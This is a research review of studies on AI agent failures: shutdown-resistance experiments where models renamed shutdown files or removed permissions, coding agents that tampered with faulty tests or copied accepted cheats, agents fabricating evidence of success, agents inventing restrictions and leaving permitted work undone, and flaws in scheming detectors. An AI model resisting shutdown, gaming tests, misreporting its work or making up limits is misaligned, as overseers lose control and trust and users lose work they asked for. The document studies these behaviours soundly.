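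Palisade tried several wordings of the order to allow a shutdown. The strongest, in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, gave the order priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the sabotage but did not end it. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and reports that models obeyed the order less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user.

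Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment to find out why this happens, and published the results in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted the model as complying if it requested the next problem on its next turn, which triggered the shutdown.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
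| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early or save them, so the 7% doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Some of the remaining 16% in the second condition look more serious, because Gemini tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the permission to run it.

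Gemini's reasoning suggests that it was often confused. An LLM judge found that in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, the model wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the warning, there were far fewer non-compliant runs, but the share rose to 89%. In some runs, Gemini stopped making tool calls because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The team therefore told it to keep requesting problems. The same revision also settled which instruction took priority, so the rise from 84% to 100% reflects both changes.

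The team concludes that a conflict between two of the user's instructions explains the behaviour better than a drive to survive. Two results strongly support this. The threat of replacement made no difference, and neither Gemini nor the two OpenAI models tested resisted once the maths was done. (No failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.) The team also ran Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own, which suggests that small differences in wording explain much of the disagreement between the two groups.

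In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the second condition wasn't very ambiguous, because a person who had agreed to hand over their pen if someone interrupted a maths quiz would not hide the pen. One of the researchers replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice there announced that taking the key would end the game early, the researcher argued, most players would assume this was part of the puzzle.

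Another reader objects that an agent may resist a shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, and still obey when someone tells it plainly that obeying matters more. In that case, the agent resisted for a purpose and obeyed because the order outweighed that purpose.

Given that objection, the experiment gives good evidence that survival was not an end in itself, but no evidence that the resistance was clumsy. When Gemini renamed a file to stop a shutdown, it did what it set out to do. If it believed the shutdown was part of the puzzle, this was a mistake of judgement. If it knew the user wanted the shutdown, it was a deliberate departure to finish the maths. Clarifying an instruction can show whether a model misunderstood the priorities or disregarded them, but neither is an execution error.

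### Changing only the label

Rewriting an instruction can alter an agent's behaviour in several ways at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested smaller changes on teams of coding agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. If an agent found the task impossible, it was supposed to write ABORT and explain why.

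It is also hard to cheat by accident here, because an agent has to either tamper with the test or write code that recognises a particular input and returns the wrong answer that the test expects. Vaid counted a submission as honest if it used a general formula that happened to fit the tests. A program flagged suspicious submissions, which were then read by language models that didn't know the experimental condition. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct, rising to at least 99.4% after a revision.

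Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each submission. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added one line to the record about the teammate's code to say that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised the teammate. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Clumsiness can't explain the drop, because the agents had the same problem, rule and code to copy as before.

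The agents might still have believed that an accepted cheat was allowed, which would be a wrong belief about the rule. Some of their written reasoning fits that explanation, such as a remark that earlier records showed the approach "was deemed acceptable". A further experiment weakens this explanation. Vaid added a note to the record that the test was faulty, so an agent could no longer suppose that the user wanted the test's answer. The table shows how many agents then passed the faulty test.

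| Model | Accepted cheat in the record | The same, plus a note that the test is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 81% |

About half of the cheating by GPT-4.1 and Terra disappeared, so part of it may have come from treating the test as correct. The remaining cheating is harder to excuse as a mistake, particularly Luna's. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when given the same problems with an accepted cheat visible, so the instructions were clear enough for at least one model to follow.

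Incentives also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 44% cheated with no example to copy. Without that statement, only 6% cheated in teams with an empty record. These two groups differ in other ways too, but single agents who weren't given the statement cheated at a rate of 7%, which suggests that the statement made most of the difference.

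Vaid also considers a second explanation, that agents learn a method from the record. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60. And when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Permission and know-how probably both contributed, and in either case the agent carried out the forbidden act as it intended.

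Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A probe (a simple detector trained on that activity) measured how closely the model's state resembled its state when told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for having explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The 95% intervals overlap, so this result adds less evidence than the behavioural experiments.

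### When the same failure repeats

Rerunning a task seems a natural way to separate accidents from plans, since an accident should vary and a plan should not. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the correct answer. Variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has only bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has mostly variance. The measure they report, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of the total, added up over all the questions:

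error-incoherence = (sum of variance) / (sum of error)

It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and measured the squared distance from a perfect score. A single test shows what this means. If the model passes with probability p, its average error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves

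p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

so the incoherence of the error on one test is just the pass rate. A model that fails every time scores 0, and one that fails in one run out of ten scores 0.9. With several tests, the average pass rate no longer settles the matter. A model that always passes one test and always fails another scores 0, while a model that passes each of them half the time scores 0.5, although both pass half the tests on average.

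Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repair and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was just because harder questions take longer, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were still much less consistent, at about the same accuracy.

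The effect of model size on the consistency of errors depended on how hard the questions were. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as the smaller models', though that trend is noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for before they could pursue it reliably.

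Averaging several of o4-mini's attempts at science questions reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. An agent can rarely do this, because it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file to try again.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence that systems behave inconsistently on long tasks is good, but the consistency of a failure is weaker evidence of whether it was deliberate.

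An agent can make the same error every time without intending to. The flight-booking model that assumed it was still 2024 would send the same wrong date on every attempt, so all of its error would count as bias. A misread policy would have the same effect. Deliberate cheating can also be inconsistent. If an agent decides to cheat in one run out of ten, the formula gives its errors an incoherence of 0.9. Among Vaid's agents, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases alone and in 94% after seeing an accepted cheat. If those rates were the same on every problem, the incoherence of its rule-breaking would be 0.93 alone and 0.06 in the team, although the forbidden act was the same.

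The researchers acknowledge a related limit. Part of a model's bias can come from a training objective that differs from what its developers wanted. The researchers believe their tasks contained little of this kind of bias, but worry that it would dominate where developers have specified the objective badly. For example, a model rewarded for passing faulty tests might learn to cheat consistently.

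### What the agent knew when it acted

A label for a whole run usually omits the timing needed to tell whether an agent had registered a rule. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair has one version that the agent should complete and another with a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail in the request or two contradictory records.

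An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and random choice can't exceed 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

Some agents held back too late, which the study calls post-hoc abstention. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and tells the user that the rebooking failed. The user is left without a flight.

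The cancellation worked as intended, so it isn't an execution error. It probably wasn't a deliberate departure either, because the agent learned about the missing seat only after it had cancelled. Not checking first was a mistake of judgement. If the agent had seen that there were no seats and cancelled anyway, the explanation would be very different, but the benchmark could give the same score. One check records whether a forbidden action took place, and an LLM judge reads the final reply, but neither establishes what the agent knew when it acted.

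In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is using its tools, so a reader of those transcripts would need to compare the step where the agent saw the problem with the step where it acted. Each model attempted each task only once, so the results don't show which failures would recur.

The agent in the flight example reported its failure openly. If it had knowingly given a false report to hide the failure, that would have been better evidence of intent. Agents sometimes claim success after a step has failed, but they may do so because they mistakenly believe the step worked.

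Measuring only concealment creates a different problem, because it misses open objections. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which models learned that their developers were about to deploy a harmful system alongside them. A detector for covert action flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in 12% of its 60 runs. A second classifier, which had matched a person's labels on all 35 transcripts in a blind check, showed that the model had responded in every run, objecting openly in the other 88%. The detector was right about secret sabotage, but its figure would be a badly wrong estimate of how often the model noticed the problem.

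### Reading intent into confusion

All of these tests rely on an observer's interpretation, and observers have misread other minds before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took it as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had unknowingly cued Nim, and that much of the signing was repetition that went on until food arrived.

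Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that some AI research makes similar mistakes. Their most relevant example is a study of models playing a strong chess program. They accept that o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the state of the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, although such a move may simply be a bad one.

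They also object to experiments without a proper comparison. Perfect behaviour is a poor baseline, because random variation alone will produce some departures from it. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. They argue that this experiment would have the same structure as many shutdown tests, but nobody would call the result a threat to humanity, because it lacks the menacing story that accounts for much of the alarm about those tests.

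The need for comparisons is hard to dispute when measuring how often something happens, but they matter less for showing that it can happen. One well-documented run in which an agent edits the board file and explains why is enough to show that the agent can do it, though a single odd move is not.

Their objection to words such as "pretending" and "understand" is less convincing. They argue that a model can play many roles, as an actor can, so its behaviour in one scenario may be weak evidence about the model in general. However, users mostly deal with one role, the assistant, and that role can have stable aims even if the underlying model can play others. Deception also can't be defined without reference to beliefs, because deceiving someone means making them believe what you think is false. Using these words to describe behaviour, as this report does with its categories of error, preserves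 the distinction between an error and a deliberate departure without making a claim about the model's inner life.

The DeepMind and Vaid experiments largely meet the demand for controls, but their results differed. Once DeepMind's team made the instructions clear, the apparent defiance disappeared. Vaid's agents had a clear rule from the start, and many broke it even after being told in a note that the test was wrong. Someone who read only a few transcripts from each study might have given the behavior in both the same label.

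### When slips become rare

Interpretation errors also distort comparisons between model generations. Suppose a labeller catches 80% of deliberate acts and wrongly flags 10% of slips as deliberate. An older model has 100 failures, made up of 95 slips and 5 deliberate acts. A newer model makes 20 slips on the same tasks and commits the same 5 deliberate acts.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
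| Slips | 95 | 20 |
| Deliberate acts | 5 | 5 |
| Deliberate acts correctly flagged | 4 | 4 |
| Slips wrongly flagged | 9.5 | 2 |
| Reported share of deliberate acts | 13.5% | 24% |
| True share of deliberate acts | 5% | 20% |

The older and newer models each committed 5 deliberate acts, and the newer one made no more slips than the older. Both reported figures obscure this. The share of failures flagged as deliberate rises from 13.5% to 24%, which makes the newer model look more prone to deliberate acts. The number of flags falls from 13.5 to 6, which makes it look as if deliberate acts fell by more than half. Slips account for about 70% of the older model's flags and a third of the newer model's.

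If the labeller's two rates are known, rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's reported share gives the true one. With r for the reported share, and s and f for the labeller's rates of 80% and 10%, the true share is

(r − f) / (s − f)

which gives 5% for the older model and 20% for the newer one. But the result is fragile when deliberate acts are rare. If the researcher believed that f was 13% instead of 10%, the estimate for the older model would fall from 5% to 0.7%, while the estimate for the newer model would fall only from 20% to about 16%.

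Real detectors can have error rates far above 10%. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a test in which the agent had to write a ranking into a file that started out empty. The detector checked the file on the first turn, when the agent had only read it, and recorded a covert violation because the required items were missing. Nothing the agent did later could remove the flag. Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. The project's strongest sign of scheming, in OpenAI's o1, came entirely from this fault, and the researchers discovered the fault only when they read the transcripts.

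## Finding out what the remaining failures are

If newer agents make fewer slips, something else must cause their remaining failures. Some studies look for the error that made each run fail, and others check the result of the work instead of the form of the tool calls. Both kinds mostly find wrong beliefs, missing facts and unchecked results, along with some forgotten requirements.

### The error that decides a run

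*Failure as a Process*, a July 2026 paper from University College London and Nanjing University, draws on runs by seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model worked in three harnesses on the same 89 command-line tasks. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, then two people independently read each one and decided the final labels. They agreed well on the causes (kappa 0.83), although both had started from the same draft.

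The team marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, which the annotators judged with hindsight; lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the decisive errors came by step 7, but the median first visible sign came at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

| Group | What the agent did or met | Share of decisive errors |
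|---|---|---|
| Misused available information (57.9%) | Acted on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% |
| | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Misread output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Lacked competence (32.8%) | Lacked knowledge of the subject or the tool | 24.0% |
| | Chose a sound strategy but executed it badly | 8.8% |
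| Environment and other (9.4%) | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misused information was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, but its share ranged from 44% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4 alone, it was 57% in one harness and 80% in another.

### A website in the wrong folder

One run by GPT-5 shows how a decisive error can stay hidden. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git records. At step 2, it used a single command to search for the repository and try to move into it. The move failed, but the terminal printed nothing. If the search finds no repository, a command written this way moves to the current folder, which counts as a success. The agent took the lack of output to mean that it was inside the repository.

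At step 6, the agent ran two Git commands to set up a branch and again saw no output. It then spent steps 7 to 22 writing the pages in the wrong folder, without seeing any error messages. At step 23, it tried to record the finished site in Git and got an error saying that the folder was not a repository.

A search for failed commands would therefore point to step 23, 21 steps after the damage was done. The command at step 23 was correct for the folder the agent believed it was in. The early command was careless, but the run failed because the agent was wrong about which folder it was in, which it could have checked by printing the folder's name. Git also normally prints an error when someone runs the commands from step 6 outside a repository. If the harness didn't pass that error on, it is partly to blame.

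### How much of this is clumsiness?

The 8.8% for badly executed strategies doesn't exactly match the share of execution errors. An agent that chooses the right algorithm but can't write it correctly belongs in that row, though its problem may be a lack of skill rather than a slip. The 14.9% for neglected requirements also includes forgotten ones, which are lapses and so count as execution errors. If every case in both rows were an execution error, the share would be 23.7%. The true figure is probably lower, but the published categories don't allow a better estimate.

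The excluded runs could also change the results. A full set would have contained 5,040 runs, but 1,197 of them ended abnormally or never finished. The team attributes this mainly to the infrastructure and the harnesses, and acknowledges that dropping timeouts and incomplete runs may introduce bias. The excluded runs could include some in which an agent sent unreadable calls until its time ran out. The 8.8% represents about 104 runs. If execution errors had ended just one in ten of the excluded runs, that would add about 120 more, although the excluded runs come from all 240 of the benchmark's tasks.

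The models all date from 2025, so the study describes the failures of that generation and can't show a trend.

### One false belief, four failed commands

In TRAVERSE, faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 8.8% in *Failure as a Process*, which used a narrower category and counted only one decisive error per failed run.

A run by Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much the two counts can differ. The agent had to create a shared folder at /srv/shared and set who could use it. It began its first command with "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, and the command failed because the terminal could not find a program called sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. Over the next three steps it tried other commands, all with sudo, and got the same error each time. It finally created the folder under /root,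 the administrator's home directory, and checked that the permissions there were correct.

The agent could write to that directory, so it was evidently already the administrator and didn't need sudo. Its second command was written to create /srv/shared first and run sudo only if that worked, so the error about sudo meant that the folder now existed.

The run contains four failed commands, but it failed because of one error, the false premise. If a newer model started from the same false premise but stopped using sudo after the first message, it would produce one failed command instead of four, and the run would still fail.

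### Errors that announce themselves

Agents can often repair an error that produces a message. In *Failure as a Process*, 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Visible warnings appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents reacted to at least one warning in 92% of the successful runs, compared with only 37% of the failed runs before lock-in. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because an agent that ignores every warning about a serious error will rarely succeed.

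Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, compared recovery from different kinds of error. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to continue from its own failed attempts, and then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. An LLM judge, whose labels people checked, decided whether the agent had recovered from each of five kinds of error:

- **planning**, such as misunderstanding the requirements
- **tool use**, such as an invalid command or a wrong argument
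- **implementation**, meaning faults in the code or files it produced
- **verification**, meaning tests that missed a fault
- **resource management**, such as wasting time or rebuilding work again and again

The trained model recovered most often from tool-use errors. For each of the other four error types, it recovered in 32% of cases or fewer. The judge counted a recovery only when later output confirmed the repair. Because it is easier to confirm a corrected command than a corrected plan from terminal output, this method may somewhat favour tool-use errors. The result comes from a nine-billion-parameter model that solved 34.8% of the tasks, far fewer than the leading models.

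Even a clear error message helps only if the agent finds the cause. In one task, an agent had to start a simulated computer reachable through network port 2222. An earlier launch had left a stopped process holding that port, so every new launch failed with a message that named the port. A version of the model trained with standard reinforcement learning changed the display, processor and network settings and kept getting the same message. The version with recovery training looked up which process was using the port, ended it and launched the simulated computer.

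In another of Xie and colleagues' examples, the agent had no message to follow. It had to make a web page that triggered a pop-up alert by itself. The supplied test script ended without running the test or printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output as a pass. The version with standard training then submitted the page, while the version with recovery training opened it in a real browser and found that no alert appeared.

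Outside monitors also often miss silent errors. *Failure as a Process* tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 could tell from the opening part of a run that the run was already past saving. Among runs that became unrecoverable after the agent neglected a requirement, the model caught 3% when given only the task's name and 22% when also given the task's requirements. Among runs that became unrecoverable because of an obstacle in the environment, which shows up in the agent's struggles, it caught 38% and 42%.

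So a model can make fewer malformed calls and still fail nearly as often, if it was already repairing most of them.

### Faked success

Few agents stop once a run is beyond saving. *Failure as a Process* found that only 18% of such runs ended soon after that point, called lock-in. In another 24%, the agent spent most of its remaining steps trying to fix the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after lock-in.

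In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence to support a claim of results or completion. In 84% of those runs, the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it.

The timing is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Lock-in is the last point before which the agent could still have recovered, and the annotators judge this from what the agent did afterward. If an agent fakes a result and stops looking for a real one, it can no longer recover, so the annotators would place lock-in at that step. In such a run, the fabrication may be what made the failure final.

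Fake evidence is harder to explain as a mistake than an unfounded claim of success is, but the study did not test whether the agents knew the evidence was false. Agents also often check their work carelessly. Sebin and colleagues found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure for all three models they tested, which tended to declare an outage solved without checking the facts. Either way, the final message from a failed run is an unreliable account of what happened.

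### Not using what the tool returned

Agents can also go wrong after a tool call succeeds. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. Each tool returned a value that contradicted what a model might remember, such as an unexpected share price, so an agent that answered from memory would give a different figure from one that used the tool's result. A fixed set of rules and two LLM judges labelled every answer by majority vote.

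| Model | Used the tool and its result | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

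Most failures were missing calls, and ignored results were the other main type. But the "missing call" label covers any answer without a valid, executed call, so it could include some malformed calls, which the published rates don't report separately. Of the two Qwen models of similar size, the newer one ignored fewer results but made a valid call less often, and its overall score was slightly lower.

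Under the strict rules, the typical model also ignored the tool's result more often in finance (12.2% of questions) than in cybersecurity (0.7%), excluding two Llama models that called tools almost indiscriminately. Soni suggests that models remember plausible share prices, which compete with the tool's answer. Because the questions allowed only one round of tool use, the test can't show whether an agent would later notice the discrepancy.

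*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed different stages of tool use in 15,456 test cases with seven models. Disturbing the tool's output hurt performance more than disturbing the tool's description, the user's request or the running environment.

### Valid calls that leave the wrong records

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment described in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, to find out whether a series of valid calls did the job. Agents handle 507 business requests, such as refunds, hotel bookings, insurance claims and staff requests for software access. A program then inspects the company's records. According to Microsoft, the checks accept any series of calls that produces the required outcome. An agent fails if it changes the wrong customer's record, leaves out a change or makes an extra one.

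Many failed attempts ended normally after calls that had changed the records and would have passed a schema check. Li and colleagues also applied fixed rules to the log to give each failed attempt one main label. Each figure in the table below is the share of a model's failures with a given label, multiplied by that model's failure rate.

| Model | Success rate | Failed with a "tool usage" label, share of all attempts | Failed with a wrong change to the records, share of all attempts |
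|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 19.3% | 54.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 31.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 40.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 53.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 32.3% | 0.7% |

"Tool usage" accounts for 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Opus 5's, but the label covers more than clumsiness, so these shares could be high even if clumsiness is fading. It includes agents that didn't recover from a tool error, tried an action before meeting its conditions, or failed to find a record and carried on as if they had. A failed lookup may be well formed but based on a wrong belief. Long runs also tend to contain at least one unsuccessful lookup, so a failure classified by fixed rules may get this label even when a later decision caused it.

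The figures show that wrong changes became much rarer in both companies' newer models, but not how many malformed calls remain. Counting those would require dividing the "tool usage" group into unreadable calls, wrong values and failures to respond to a valid refusal.

### The right documents and the wrong accounts

Accounting tasks show in more detail what agents do with correct information. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks at invented companies, each presented as it stood at the end of a month. Agents had to find the relevant files, reconcile accounts and prepare entries. The researchers had an LLM judge classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, using categories they developed with accountants.

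None of the 74 failures involved tool use. Reasoning failures made up 79% of the total for Claude Fable 5, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The agents usually found the right documents and often calculated the right intermediate figures, but applied them wrongly. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

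In one run, Muse Spark had to check whether a law firm had recorded its clients' costs in the right account. It made 41 tool calls and found that the ledger and the account both showed zero, so it reported that they matched. Both were zero because the firm had entered $23,500 of lawyers' fees as an ordinary expense, in a different account. The agent had retrieved the bills but hadn't opened the document that explained how to treat them. Its answer met 11 of the task's 24 criteria.

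The agents may still have made execution errors, even though none of the runs showed a tool-use failure. In seven of the 74 runs, the agent worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. Benchek and colleagues call this forgetting and class it as a reasoning failure, but at least some of these cases look like lapses. The sample is also small and includes only low-scoring runs. Finding no tool-use failures in 74 runs is compatible with a true share of up to about 4%.

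A second experiment also suggests that clumsy tool calls account for few of the points these agents lose. It compared a basic harness with one that blocks repeated calls, checks arguments before running a call, and tells the model when it has requested an unavailable tool. The second harness raised scores by an average of 1.2 percentage points across eight models, and the only statistically reliable gain was 7.5 points for Grok 4.5. Even that gain may have come from another feature of the second harness, which let agents hand work to helper agents.

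### Assistants that wait too long

*OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of the remaining failures for models current in late 2026. In it, an agent looks after one person's affairs for 60 simulated days. The agent gets no task list, so it has to notice problems in letters, records and other events and deal with them before a deadline. For example, an insurer might report a premium as unpaid when an earlier bank receipt shows the payment.

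Six models each went through eight such simulations three times, with 24 problems per simulation. GPT-6 Astra did best, resolving 61.6% of the problems, though it ran in a different harness from the other models. The researchers then looked for the main obstacle in each failure, excluding 160 failures caused only by normal limits such as daily quotas. LLMs proposed a label for each obstacle, and people checked every label against the original run.

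| Main obstacle | All six models | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts the agent didn't obtain, combine or retain | 30.2% | 46.3% | 46.9% | 24.9% |
| An available action it didn't take or adjust | 21.3% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 12.9% |
| A restriction it made up | 18.9% | 23.4% | 2.4% | 29.8% |
| Wrong or outdated information in use | 6.4% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Execution error | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
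| Too little evidence to tell | 21.3% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 18.8% |

The execution row covers wrong parameters, actions aimed at the wrong object and steps in the wrong order, but only where the error still blocked the task. It leaves out parameter errors that the agent repaired, so the 2.0% is comparable with a count of decisive errors, not with a rate of malformed calls. Some lapses are probably in other rows, because the first row includes facts that an agent read but didn't retain.

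Loss of context explains only some of the failures. The researchers saved the exact prompts from two of the three rounds for the five models in the shared harness. In 35.5% of these models' failures in those rounds, the last prompt the model received before the deadline still contained all the key facts.

One of Qwen's runs shows how an agent can invent a restriction. On day 19, it asked for a review of the user's rent, and the system rejected the request because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, though nothing in the rejection was about a missing record, and saved a note to try again when it arrived. On day 24, it reported that it hadn't retried because no such record had come. All of these calls were well-formed, including the one that saved the note.

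Zhang and colleagues tested whether a false note could cause this kind of inaction. At six points in different simulations, they gave an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly banned it from contacting someone. The agent made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with this note, and in 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning. It made the inquiry in all 60 trials with a corrected note, which explained that it could ask a question but not make a commitment. The tools and records stayed the same, so the false belief had caused the inaction. When contact really was forbidden, the agent didn't attempt it in any of 360 trials.

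### Failing the same task again

Repeated attempts at the same tasks give another hint of how many failures are accidents. In ThinkingBox, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have got all 20 attempts right on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. Its failures were all on the remaining tasks, where it succeeded in about 36% of attempts on average.

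Qwen3.8-27B failed much less predictably. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 10.9% of them in all 20 attempts. More of its failures could therefore be slips, although an agent can also reason differently from one attempt to the next.

In OptionWorld, 64.8% of the failures involved a problem that the same model failed to resolve in all three rounds. If every problem had been equally hard for a given model, chance alone would have made that share about 41%. The excess suggests that certain problems are especially hard for certain models. Some of these failures could still be execution errors, because a model can slip on the same problem more than once.

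Today's models were capable of solving most of these problems. In the shared harness, a model failed the same problem three times in 425 cases, and in 305 of those, another model resolved the problem at least once. In one of those 305 cases, a supplier had granted a credit but was still about to collect the full payment. DeepSeek obtained the user's approval and resolved the problem in all three rounds. Grok 4.6 acted after the deadline in the first round, saved a reminder but took no outside action in the second, and only monitored the conflict in the third.
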